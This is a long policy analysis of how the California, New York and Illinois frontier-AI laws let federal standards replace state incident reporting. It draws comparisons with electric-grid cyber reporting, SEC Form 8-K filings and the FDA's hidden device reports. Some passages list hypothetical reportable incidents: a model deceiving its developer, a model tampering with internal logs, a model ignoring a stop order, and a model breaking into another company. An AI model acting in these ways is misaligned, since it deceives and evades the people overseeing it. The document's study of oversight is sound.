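The Legislature did not define "substantially equivalent". A federal rule that allowed six months to report would plainly fail, but a rule that is stricter in one respect and laxer in another is harder to judge. For example, a rule might require a report of any theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt, but allow 30 days to file it. Officials would learn of more incidents, but later. Cal OES could weigh the rule as a whole and accept it, or compare it with California's part by part and reject it. The part-by-part comparison fits the Legislature's findings better, because they stress timely reports, but an official could reasonably argue for accepting the rule.

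A federal standard could also copy California's definition word for word and still be weaker in practice, because the federal agency would decide what "materially increased catastrophic risk" meant under its own rule. If the agency read the phrase narrowly, a developer could adopt that reading and say it had met the federal standard, and therefore the state's. Cal OES would then have to argue that two identically worded rules were not equivalent.

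Federal agencies can often publish or change guidance without inviting public comment, which they usually have to do before adopting a regulation. An agency that wanted to help developers could issue a lenient reporting document within weeks. But Cal OES would have to adopt a regulation before the document had any effect in California, and the state's usual procedure gives the public at least 45 days to comment.

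The greater danger is that the agency weakens its guidance after California accepts it. Cal OES would have to revoke the designation, but developers could rely on the weaker text until it did. Cal OES could avoid this by designating a dated version of the document, so that later changes would have no effect in California.

The clause does give voluntary federal guidance some legal force. A company can normally ignore such guidance without penalty, but once a developer has chosen it as its way of complying with SB 53, ignoring it violates state law.

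The most serious weakness is that a developer could correctly report an incident to a federal agency without California ever seeing the report, because the clause states that the federal document "does not need to require" reports to the state. The incident would also be missing from California's annual summary, which covers only reports that Cal OES has reviewed. The Food and Drug Administration's alternative reporting route for medical devices also kept reports out of the place where people would look for them.

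The missing report would also make enforcement harder, because California's attorney general can't easily tell whether a developer has met a federal standard without seeing what the developer filed. The developer's declaration helps a little, since Cal OES can learn from it which federal agency to ask, but state law cannot require that agency to answer.

Finally, the clause does not say when a developer must make its declaration. Suppose a designated guidance document starts the reporting clock only once a company confirms an incident. A developer finds evidence of an incident and investigates under California's ordinary rule. On day 14, with the investigation still open, it declares that it will follow the federal document and argues that no report is due yet. The text does not clearly forbid this or prevent the developer from switching back a month later. Cal OES could reduce the risk by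 refusing to designate a standard with such a late trigger, or by stating in its regulation that a declaration applies only to later incidents.

### The New York and Illinois versions

New York and Illinois started from California's clause but changed it in different ways.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the state designate a standard that qualifies? | No | No | Yes |
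| How does it designate one? | By regulation | By regulation | On the agency's website |
| What must the standard match? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
| Which state duties can it replace? | Incident reports and emergency alerts | Incident reports and emergency alerts | Potentially any duty in the act |
| Does the state get a copy of the federal report? | Not necessarily | Yes, at the same time | Not necessarily |
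| What if the standard stops qualifying? | The state must revoke the designation | The state must revoke the designation | The agency must issue "updated guidance documents" |

The New York State Senate closed the largest gap in California's clause by requiring a developer that uses the federal route to send New York's office a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. New York's officials would still learn of the incident on the same day as federal officials. This is a considerable difference from California's mechanism, although the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's as mirroring it. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, includes the copying requirement in its restatement of the law as enacted.

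If a federal agency reads the definition so narrowly that the developer doesn't have to report to it, there is no federal report to copy, so New York receives nothing either.

Illinois makes designation mandatory. Its emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, "shall designate" federal documents that meet the conditions. If a document clearly qualified and the agency refused, a developer could ask a court to order the designation. The duty does not relax the conditions, so if no federal document meets them, the agency cannot designate one.

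Of the three states, only Illinois requires the federal standard to include independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly specified that these audits must cover both incident reporting and the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's own annual audit does not cover the section on incident reports, so a developer on the federal route might face a closer check of its reporting than one that followed Illinois law directly.

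Illinois also offers more relief to a developer that meets the federal standard, treating it as complying with "this Act", while the other two states excuse it only from their reporting rules. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the Illinois mechanism broader than the other two for this reason, among others. Read literally, the clause might excuse a developer from the act's whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster reads it as replacing only the "corresponding requirements", which seems right, because passing a federal audit does not show that a developer refrained from punishing an employee who complained.

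Illinois's law is weakest on what happens when a federal standard stops qualifying. The law doesn't require the agency to revoke the designation, and a developer's protection lasts until the developer withdraws. A company could therefore argue that it can keep following a standard the agency has abandoned. The agency would reply that the clause protects only developers that follow a *designated* standard, and it would probably win. California and New York avoided this dispute by mentioning revocation in their laws.

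In all three states, breaking the federal standard also violates state law. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* points out that this could let the Illinois attorney general enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce. That would be useful if a federal agency published a sound reporting rule and then didn't enforce it. But Illinois, like California, has no right to a copy of the federal report, so its attorney general might not know that anything was missing.

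### When one state accepts a standard and another does not

Each state decides for itself, and a developer has to make a separate declaration in each. A developer would gain little if the states disagreed.

Suppose that at noon on Monday 3 May 2027, a developer learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, and that this also counts as "discovering" the incident under California law. Two possible federal rules both use the states' definition of an incident, start the reporting period at that moment and require no audits, but one allows 10 days to report and the other 72 hours.

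California could designate either rule, since both deadlines are shorter than its own 15-day deadline. New York could accept only the 72-hour rule, unless it interpreted "substantially equivalent" very broadly. Illinois could accept neither, because neither requires audits.

| Recipient | No state designates a rule | California designates the 10-day rule | California and New York designate the 72-hour rule |
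|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Only if federal law requires a report | Thursday 13 May | Noon, Thursday 6 May |
| Cal OES | Tuesday 18 May | No report | No report |
| New York | Noon, Thursday 6 May | Noon, Thursday 6 May | Copy of the federal report, by noon on Thursday 6 May |
| Illinois | Noon, Thursday 6 May | Noon, Thursday 6 May | Noon, Thursday 6 May |

The developer has to write a report by 6 May in every case. California's designation only saves it from sending that report to one more office. Cal OES loses much more, because it would receive the report only if New York or the federal agency passed it on.

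A lenient federal deadline can't delay the first warning to a state as long as Illinois or New York keeps its own rule. The risk of delay would be much greater if all three states accepted the same weak standard, but the Illinois audit condition makes that unlikely.

### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI had asked California for a much more generous arrangement. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 11 August 2025, seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they either signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

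OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it had already committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models for capabilities relevant to national security. Under its own proposal, OpenAI would therefore have met California's requirements from the start.

Lehane argued that separate state rules would duplicate the European and federal ones, and that national bodies could do tests that a state could not, especially those that need classified or other sensitive information. The second argument has some force for testing dangerous capabilities but much less for incident reports, because an emergency office doesn't need to be able to evaluate a model to receive a short description of what went wrong. Lehane also warned that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored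 them.

The Legislature kept the idea of a substitute but changed its terms. OpenAI's letter asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a framework or an agreement, while SB 53 does so only if they meet a standard. Under OpenAI's wording, a company that signed the Code and then reported a cyberattack three weeks late would still have counted as compliant in California. The enacted clause also replaces only the duty to report incidents, while the letter's proposal covered the state's requirements in general. The clause resembles the letter closely enough that some influence is plausible, but its extent is unclear.

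The enacted text accepts only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, so it excludes the EU Code. The Code would have trouble qualifying even without the word "federal", because its reportable events do not include deception of a developer, which is one of California's four kinds of critical safety incident.

An agreement with CAISI probably does not qualify either. It is neither a law nor a regulation, and it binds only the parties that sign it, whereas "guidance document" normally means something an agency publishes for everyone it concerns. The agreement OpenAI described was also about evaluating models, not reporting incidents. CAISI could meet the "guidance document" requirement by publishing guidance that told all frontier developers how to report incidents to it. Cal OES could then consider the guidance on its merits.

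OpenAI's version did appear in an Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which is separate from the similarly named law the governor signed in July 2026. The bill would shield developers from liability for some catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

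Even that bill would not have let a European incident report replace an Illinois one, because it does not require incident reporting. It does show that legislators can write a clause that accepts the EU Code when they want to. The law Illinois enacted follows California in accepting only federal documents.

### The federal cyber incident law

The lack of any designation so far is unsurprising, mainly because no existing federal document seems to meet the conditions. The New York and Illinois clauses also do not take effect until January 2027. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers find the state's reporting portal, mentions no federal alternative.

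The closest federal law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires companies in critical sectors, including energy and information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. This requirement depends on a final rule from CISA. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for finalizing it.

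CIRCIA's timing would satisfy all three states. For thefts of model weights, it could be stricter than their laws, because a serious loss of confidential data can be reportable under CIRCIA without any injury. But CIRCIA deals with breaches of computer systems. If a model ignored an order to stop a machine and the machine injured a worker, CIRCIA would require no report unless the event also involved a breach. It would also require no report if a model deceived its developer without compromising a system.

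CIRCIA also fails the condition about a federal law's purpose. Congress passed it to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, not to address the catastrophic risk from frontier models that the state laws define. A cyberattack by a model is one form of that risk, but if helping to detect cyberattacks were enough to meet the condition, almost any security law would meet it.

Cal OES probably could not fill the gaps by designating CIRCIA together with another document. It may designate "one or more" documents, but the natural reading is that each must meet all the conditions.

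CIRCIA is more useful as a model for a better clause, because it has its own substitution rule. A company does not have to report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. This exception applies only if CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a way to share the reports. With a condition like that, California could have accepted a federal standard and still learned about the incidents.

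### The voluntary framework of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. Wilson Sonsini says it directs several departments and security agencies to take a more active role on AI risks while maintaining the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

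The framework's voluntary status doesn't disqualify it, because guidance can qualify. The bigger problem is that it concerns early access, which lets officials look for dangers before a model's release, while the state laws require a notice after something has gone wrong. A framework that provided only for access would contain no reporting requirement for Cal OES to compare with California's.

The federal framework also might not cover the same developers as state law. Crowell & Moring notes that the order sets no computing power threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers. If the director chose only models with unusual hacking abilities, some frontier developers could fall outside the framework.

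Secrecy is another obstacle. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were withholding details of the framework. Cal OES could hardly invite public comment on whether a document was equivalent to state law if the public could not read it. It would also be strange to hold a developer liable under state law for violating a standard that state courts might struggle to obtain.

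These obstacles would mostly disappear if the administration published an incident-reporting annex to the framework. An annex is probably the easiest way to create a federal substitute without Congress, and it would put some pressure on Cal OES to decide what "substantially equivalent" means.

### Bills in Congress

One pending bill comes close to the states' text, though it cannot qualify until Congress passes it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill went to two committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a month later Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was still pressing for a committee session in September to amend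 and vote on it. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also wanted to add language on containing models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats much of the states' definition of catastrophic risk and uses their term "critical safety incident". The first item in its definition of that term is unauthorised access to model weights. The Act's purpose would clearly satisfy the state clauses. Whether its reporting rule was equivalent to the states' rules would depend on the details, especially what triggers a report and when the report is due. A deadline that met California's standard could still be too late for New York's.

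The bill might also satisfy Illinois, at least for some companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists independent audits among the requirements that vary with a developer's size. Illinois would have to check that the audits covered incident reporting and applied to every large frontier developer. If only the very largest companies had to undergo them, the bill would not meet the Illinois condition.

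However, the bill might leave no state reporting rules for a federal standard to replace. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists incident reporting among the subjects covered. The word "new" could be read to spare existing state laws, in which case the deemed-compliance clauses would let states accept the FRONTIER Act as a substitute. But Obernolte's stated aim of a uniform national standard is evidence against that reading.

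Other proposals in Congress differ on what they would require, but several would also override state law:

- Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have done so for three years.
- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as well as overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
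- PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on 25 June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. A report on what a model can do is different from a report on what it has done, so this bill alone would probably not meet the state conditions.

If Congress overrides the states' reporting rules, developers will have no state duty to satisfy and will not need the deemed-compliance clauses. The clauses matter only if the state laws survive alongside a federal standard, which could happen if Congress passes a reporting law that leaves them in place, or if it passes no such law and a federal agency publishes its own guidance.

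## Cyberattack reports by US electric utilities and listed companies

California's SB 53 is less than a year old and its incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot yet tell how AI developers classify borderline events. Public counts do exist for reports under two older US rules on cyberattacks. One defined reportable incidents so narrowly that electric utilities reported none for two years. The other lets listed companies choose between a mandatory and a voluntary item on the same form, and at first most chose the mandatory item even when they had not determined that it applied.

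### Two years without a report from the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the companies that run the electricity grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standard in force in 2015 and 2016 required utilities to notify an information-sharing centre run by NERC within one hour of determining that a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident" had occurred. No utility reported one in either year.

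Order No. 848, published as FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), compared this zero with figures from two other federal sources for 2016. The Energy Department's form for electric disturbances recorded four cyber incidents, two actual attacks and two suspected. A Department of Homeland Security team for industrial control systems responded to 59 incidents in the energy sector. The figure of 59 is a poor comparison because it includes oil and gas companies, and the team did not count electricity separately.

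Utilities reported zero incidents because NERC's glossary defined a reportable incident more narrowly than a "Cyber Security Incident". The broader term included any attempt to get through the electronic perimeter around a utility's critical systems. But a utility had to report an incident only if the incident had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", meaning the core jobs that keep the grid running. A utility therefore didn't have to report an intruder it blocked at the perimeter. On the usual reading, it also didn't have to report one who got in, looked around for a month and left without changing anything.

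NERC blamed the lack of reports on the definition of a reportable incident rather than on the utilities. It warned in 2017 that the lack of reports did not mean the risk was low, and recommended that the definition include "zero-consequence incidents that might be precursors to something more serious". FERC agreed and did not accuse any utility of breaking the rule.

The old wording could be read more broadly, though. EnergySec, an industry security group, told FERC that "compromise" need not imply harm, so an attacker who had gained the ability to disrupt a task had already compromised it. If that is right, a utility would have had to report an intruder who could disrupt a task but hadn't. Nothing in the order establishes that utilities found such intruders in 2015 or 2016 and did not report them, so the zero reports in those years are good evidence that the rule was narrow but very weak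 evidence that utilities evaded it.

The Energy Department received reports of four incidents and NERC received none. This difference is not evidence of forum shopping, because the two bodies used different definitions and a report to one did not replace a report to the other. The utility Arizona Public Service asked FERC to accept copies of the Energy Department form. FERC instead ordered a separate, broader reporting requirement, although NERC now accepts that form as one way of filing.

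### What FERC changed

FERC told NERC to make utilities report attempted compromises as well as successful ones. The new standard, which took effect on 1 January 2021, covers attempts to compromise the electronic perimeter or the systems that control and monitor access to it, such as firewalls. A successful compromise of a critical system must now be reported even if the system keeps working. In its 2019 order approving the standard, FERC repeated NERC's example of malware on a device that still works.

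The 2018 order also required minimum contents for each report, deadlines based on severity, and a public, anonymised summary every year. Utilities would have to send their reports to the Homeland Security team as well as to NERC's information-sharing centre.

Several industry groups opposed a wider mandatory rule, arguing that it would duplicate voluntary information sharing and draw staff away from it. FERC answered that utilities already had to log failed login attempts, so reporting the relevant ones would add little work.

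Another objection, about what counts as an attempted attack, turned out to matter more. ITC, a transmission company, described a regular stream of phishing emails and attempted firewall breaches with almost no chance of success, and NERC also wanted the word "attempt" defined. FERC offered a rough definition, "an unauthorized access attempt or other confirmed suspicious activity", and left the exact threshold to NERC, which wrote a standard that let each utility set its own.

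### Seventeen reports in five years

| Year | What utilities had to report | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Compromise or disruption of a reliability task | 0 |
| 2016 | The same | 0 |
| 2021 | Compromises of covered systems, and attempts | 2 |
| 2022 | The same | 8 |
| 2023 | The same | 3 |
| 2024 | The same | 3 |
| 2025 | The same | 1 |

The counts for 2021 to 2024 come from NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025). All 16 reports in those years concerned attempts, and none met the revised definition of a Reportable Cyber Security Incident. The 2025 figure is from RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026).

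NERC thought the first year's total was low enough to investigate, according to its *Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2022). It sent a questionnaire to about 30 companies and reviewed its own audit data. According to its *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022), most of the companies had trained staff, advanced detection tools and a process for reviewing incidents. But the standard let them use subjective criteria to define an "attempt to compromise", and most of their programmes left some of that decision to staff.

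Part of the shortfall would exist even if every utility reported honestly, because the standard applies only to the most important grid systems, which utilities keep separate from their office networks. *A Collective Effort to Share Malicious Cyber Activity Benefits All*, from MRO, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, says that attackers mostly go after easier targets, such as secondary systems exposed to the internet. An attack on a utility's billing software, for example, would not appear in the table.

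The reports suggest that utilities also differ in what they consider reportable. One of the three reports for 2024 concerned 20 alerts about failed logins, from two internet addresses, on the way to a protected system. The attacker never got in. More than a few utilities very likely saw something at least as serious that year.

Some utilities may also still be applying the old test. Notes from NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team Meeting* (2025) record that companies were not categorising some events as compromises because the events did not affect the grid directly. Under the new standard, a compromise of a covered system counts even if it has no direct effect on the grid. The notes do not describe the events, so the companies may have been right to exclude them for another reason, such as the equipment being outside the standard.

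An alarming event can correctly end up in a mild category. In 2023, a vendor got into a utility's ID badge system and gave 19 of its own employees, none of them cleared, access to some of the utility's most critical systems. NERC's *2023 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2024) classes this as an attempt, probably because badge systems control physical access and the standard covers electronic access. In 2018, a commenter had asked FERC to include physical access controls, but FERC declined.

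Deliberate evasion is possible but unproven. A utility that sets a high threshold for "attempt" and reports nothing below it complies with the standard as written. NERC therefore appointed a team in July 2023 to rewrite the standard. More than two years later the work was unfinished, and NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* (2025) stated that the project was not a high priority.

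### A mandatory and a voluntary item on the same form

Companies listed on US stock markets use Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between their regular reports. Since 18 December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required them to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of the form. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision.

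Item 8.01 of the same form is for other events that a company chooses to disclose. It has no deadline and no required contents, so it would seem to suit a company that wants to reveal as little as possible.

At first, companies did the opposite, and most used Item 1.05 without saying that the incident was material. Weil, a law firm, found that 17 companies had used the item by the time SEC staff intervened in May 2024, and that only two had stated that the incident was material or that they expected it to be. BCLP's *SEC staff issues guidance for reporting cybersecurity incidents* (2024) counted filings rather than companies, including amendments, and found that fewer than five of 26 disclosed a finding of materiality.

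Listed companies seem to have over-reported because they feared being late. Ervine (2024), writing for a corporate lawyers' website, explains that companies facing scrutiny over timely disclosure chose to file before deciding whether an incident was material. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Clarifies Confusion Concerning Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* adds that companies were confused about when an incident becomes material.

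### How filings moved after May 2024

On 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material and encouraged them to disclose any others under a different item, such as 8.01. His statement, reproduced in *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024), carries a notice that it has "no legal force or effect".

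Companies followed it anyway. The most useful count is in Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), from a law firm that tracks these filings.

| Companies | Before the statement | From the statement to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, identified a material impact in the first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Disclosed under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

Debevoise counted companies, so a company that amended its filing several times counts once. But three companies filed under Item 8.01 and later under Item 1.05, and they probably appear in both rows of the last column. The periods also differ slightly, since the first Item 1.05 figure starts in December 2023 and the first Item 8.01 figure starts in January 2024. These differences are too small to explain the fall in Item 1.05's share of the disclosures from about three quarters to about a quarter.

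Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), which used a different period, also found that more companies had filed under Item 8.01 (26) than under Item 1.05 (15) since April 2024.

### Did companies use the voluntary item to avoid the mandatory one?

The number of companies reporting material incidents rose from two in the roughly five months before Gerding's statement to five in the roughly seven months after it. It should have fallen if companies had used the statement to avoid calling incidents material. These numbers are small, but they fit the simpler explanation that companies moved their immaterial incidents to the item meant for them and kept reporting material ones under the same item as before.

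SEC staff also pushed companies in this direction. Between May and July 2024 they sent 14 letters about Item 1.05 filings, and in some they questioned why the company had used that item. One letter went to AT&T, which had disclosed that hackers stole call and text records for nearly all its customers but had not yet decided whether the incident was material to its finances. AT&T argued that an incident could be material even if it had no material impact to describe, and the staff disagreed. The test under Item 1.05 is whether an incident matters to investors, so a theft that most people would call serious may not meet it.

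A company could still abuse the arrangement by filing a few vague lines under Item 8.01, stating that it had not yet determined whether the incident was material, and never finishing the analysis. Two of the three companies that later moved to Item 1.05 had begun with such a statement, so at least some companies do finish. Debevoise does not report how many of the other companies left the question open. Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* found that others described incidents only in their quarterly or annual reports, where investors would learn of them later.

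The SEC can punish a misleading voluntary filing. Flagstar, a bank, used Item 8.01 in January 2021 to disclose an attack and wrote that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. The SEC found that Flagstar had learned the day before the filing that the attackers had taken customers' social security numbers. The SEC also faulted the bank's procedures, which did not specify who should judge whether an incident was material or how to document the decision. Flagstar paid $3.5 million in December 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. The attack predates Item 1.05, and by February 2025 the SEC had brought no case under that item.

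### Attempts to repeal Item 1.05

Trade associations want the SEC to drop the requirement. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking*, which several financial industry groups submitted in May 2025, argues that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to the government and that companies struggle to tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones. Gerding's statement had addressed the second complaint a year earlier, and the shift in filings suggests that most companies understood his guidance.

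SEC chair Paul Atkins then opened a wider review of what companies must disclose. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) invited comments until 13 April on how to avoid compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. According to Freewritings.law, five banking and securities associations used the review to ask again for the rule to be repealed or, failing that, narrowed, with legal protection for forward-looking statements.

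Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices" for October 2026. The agenda entry does not mention Item 1.05, and a proposal would change nothing until the SEC adopted a final rule. Companies therefore still appear to have the same duty as in 2023.

### What carries over to AI developers

The grid standard is closer to the wording of the state AI laws. FERC greatly widened the definition, but the change brought in only about three reports a year because each utility decided for itself what counted as an attempt. The condition that a model's deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" gives developers similar discretion. If a legislature removed the injury requirement from the other categories but added a similar condition, it might get few extra reports.

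The SEC's experience suggests that companies listen closely to informal remarks by officials. Within months, a statement with no legal force changed where most companies filed. A Cal OES official sent AI developers a comparable signal by telling legislators that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold. But listed companies that stopped using Item 1.05 could file under Item 8.01 instead, so investors still learned of the incidents. The state AI laws require a report to explain why an event qualifies, so developers have no obvious place to report an event that they think falls just short.

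FERC estimates that 1,573 companies are registered under the grid's cybersecurity standards, according to PolicyRisk, though not all of them have systems that the reporting rule covers. When so many companies report nothing for two years, the definition is an obvious possible explanation. But there are far fewer frontier AI developers, so if California's first annual summary contains no incidents, they could easily have had an uneventful year.

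NERC could also compare its figures with those from other federal bodies, and it could question the utilities. Cal OES has fewer ways to check its reports. The natural comparison would be the reports the same developers send to the AI Office, but those cover different events and are not public.

Outsiders are much more likely to discover some incidents than others. Thieves who steal a listed company's data may publish it, and state laws generally require the company to tell the people affected. The company therefore has to expect the news to come out, as does an AI developer whose model breaks into another company. A utility that finds a quiet intruder on its control network can expect the news to be much less likely to come out. A developer whose model has tampered with the developer's internal logs is closer to the utility's position, so the low number of attacks that utilities report is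 the more relevant warning for that kind of incident.

A listed company that hides a material incident risks a case from the SEC and lawsuits from shareholders who overpaid for its stock. Under the state AI laws, only the attorney general can sue over a missing report. The threat of shareholder lawsuits gave listed companies an added reason to over-report, which may explain why they filed so quickly. Companies that filed under Item 1.05 did so a median of 4.5 business days after detecting an incident, although the rule let them wait until they had judged whether it was material. Most of them had not identified a material impact.

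Google's parent company and Meta are listed, so they already have to consider Item 1.05 after a cyberattack. But an incident would have to be enormous to matter to investors in companies of that size, and a model that deceived its developer without damaging the business would probably never qualify.

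## Injury and death reports by medical device makers

Medical device makers send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than a million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. That is enough for researchers to measure how often companies report late or misclassify events, which nobody can do with the handful of reports from electric utilities. For about 20 years, the FDA let some makers report in an easier way that kept millions of reports out of its public database.

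### The ordinary duty

A US device maker must report within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. This is slow by international standards. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five authorities' rules, gives the European Union's limits as two days for a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems uses the same three periods.

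The reports go into MAUDE, a public database that doctors and engineers search for signs that a device is unsafe. Manufacturers file over 95% of the reports, according to *Study* (Schneider, 2025).

The person filing a report classifies it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. They must choose death if the device may have contributed to one, or if the cause of death is unknown. A death filed under another category may not be reviewed, because death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report.

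### Spreadsheets instead of public reports

The FDA created its alternative summary reporting programme to cut paperwork. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, former FDA official Larry Kessler describes how it began. After scandals over under-reporting, device companies faced criminal penalties, and thousands of reports began to arrive each month. About 15 people reviewed them, and many reports were so alike that Kessler called the work "mind-numbing". He proposed that makers send a spreadsheet of familiar problems every quarter, half-year or year, so that reviewers could look for spikes and for anything new.

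In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Jeff Shuren, who headed the FDA's device centre, dates the programme to 1997. The FDA granted 108 exemptions from individual reporting. Each exemption covered well-known problems with a particular device, often ones already described on its label. Makers still had to report deaths individually.

The route was legal, but companies needed the FDA's approval to use it. The list of devices was short and public at first, according to Kessler. It later grew to about 100 devices, and the FDA declined to give KFF Health News a complete list. The number of reports filed this way rose from 431,000 in 2014 to 481,000 in 2017.

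### What surgeons could not find

Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during an operation, show how much the public database, MAUDE, was missing. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while makers sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports by the alternative route. A search of MAUDE would therefore have found fewer than one in 100 of that year's stapler reports.

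After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the FDA's public database of device reports and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

Hardly anyone outside the FDA knew to look elsewhere for these reports. KFF Health News found that engineers who investigate device failures for a living had never heard of the programme. Neither had Robert Califf, who was deputy commissioner and then commissioner of the FDA between 2015 and 2017.

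The programme also distorted comparisons between companies. Covidien, a Medtronic subsidiary, used the exemption for its staplers until July 2017, but its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not. A hospital comparing the two in MAUDE would have seen only part of Covidien's record. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, pointed out that sales representatives could print the public reports and ignore the rest. This gave makers a commercial reason to want an exemption, though it doesn't show that Medtronic sought one for that reason.

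Breast implants were a larger case than staplers. Their makers used summary reports for more than 350,000 apparent injuries, according to *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

The FDA said in its defence that it had received the information all along and could review it more efficiently in summary form. That argument is reasonable if only the FDA uses the reports. But the agency had been receiving stapler summaries for nearly two decades when the KFF Health News story appeared in March 2019. It began a review of stapler safety soon afterwards, and in 2021 it reclassified the devices to increase oversight. The timing suggests that outside attention prompted the review, although the FDA might have acted eventually without it.

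Reports of stapler deaths had been public throughout. An FDA official, S. Lori Brown, counted 112 deaths between 1994 and 2001 and called the number a "reason for concern" in a 2004 article. But surgeons had no data on the much larger number of malfunctions that killed nobody, which they needed to judge how often a stapler was likely to fail.

A substitute for the ordinary reporting rule can give a regulator roughly the same facts but withhold them from other people who relied on them. The FDA made this loss worse by keeping the exemptions secret. Kwazneski, a surgeon who did not know that some makers filed elsewhere, had no reason to distrust the low count. Under California's deemed-compliance clause, state officials would be the ones to lose access, since the public cannot read AI incident reports anyway.

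### The end of the programme and the routes that remained

The FDA announced in May 2019 that it would end its alternative summary reporting programme and require breast implant makers to file individual public reports (Brennan, 2019, *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting for Devices*). On 21 June it revoked the last 13 makers' exemptions and posted the reports it had received since 1999. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, while MedTech Dive put the total at more than six million reports.

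The FDA released these reports in a different form from the others, posting them as compressed files, one for each year, according to Lenz (2019), in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*. People still used them. A retired doctor in California went ahead with a lawsuit against Covidien after learning how many malfunctions the company had reported out of public view, KFF Health News later reported.

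By then the FDA had launched a replacement, in August 2018. It lets makers summarise malfunctions every quarter for more than 5,600 types of device without asking for an exemption, but bars them from including deaths or serious injuries. The summaries appear in MAUDE. The FDA can still demand individual reports when a public health problem calls for them.

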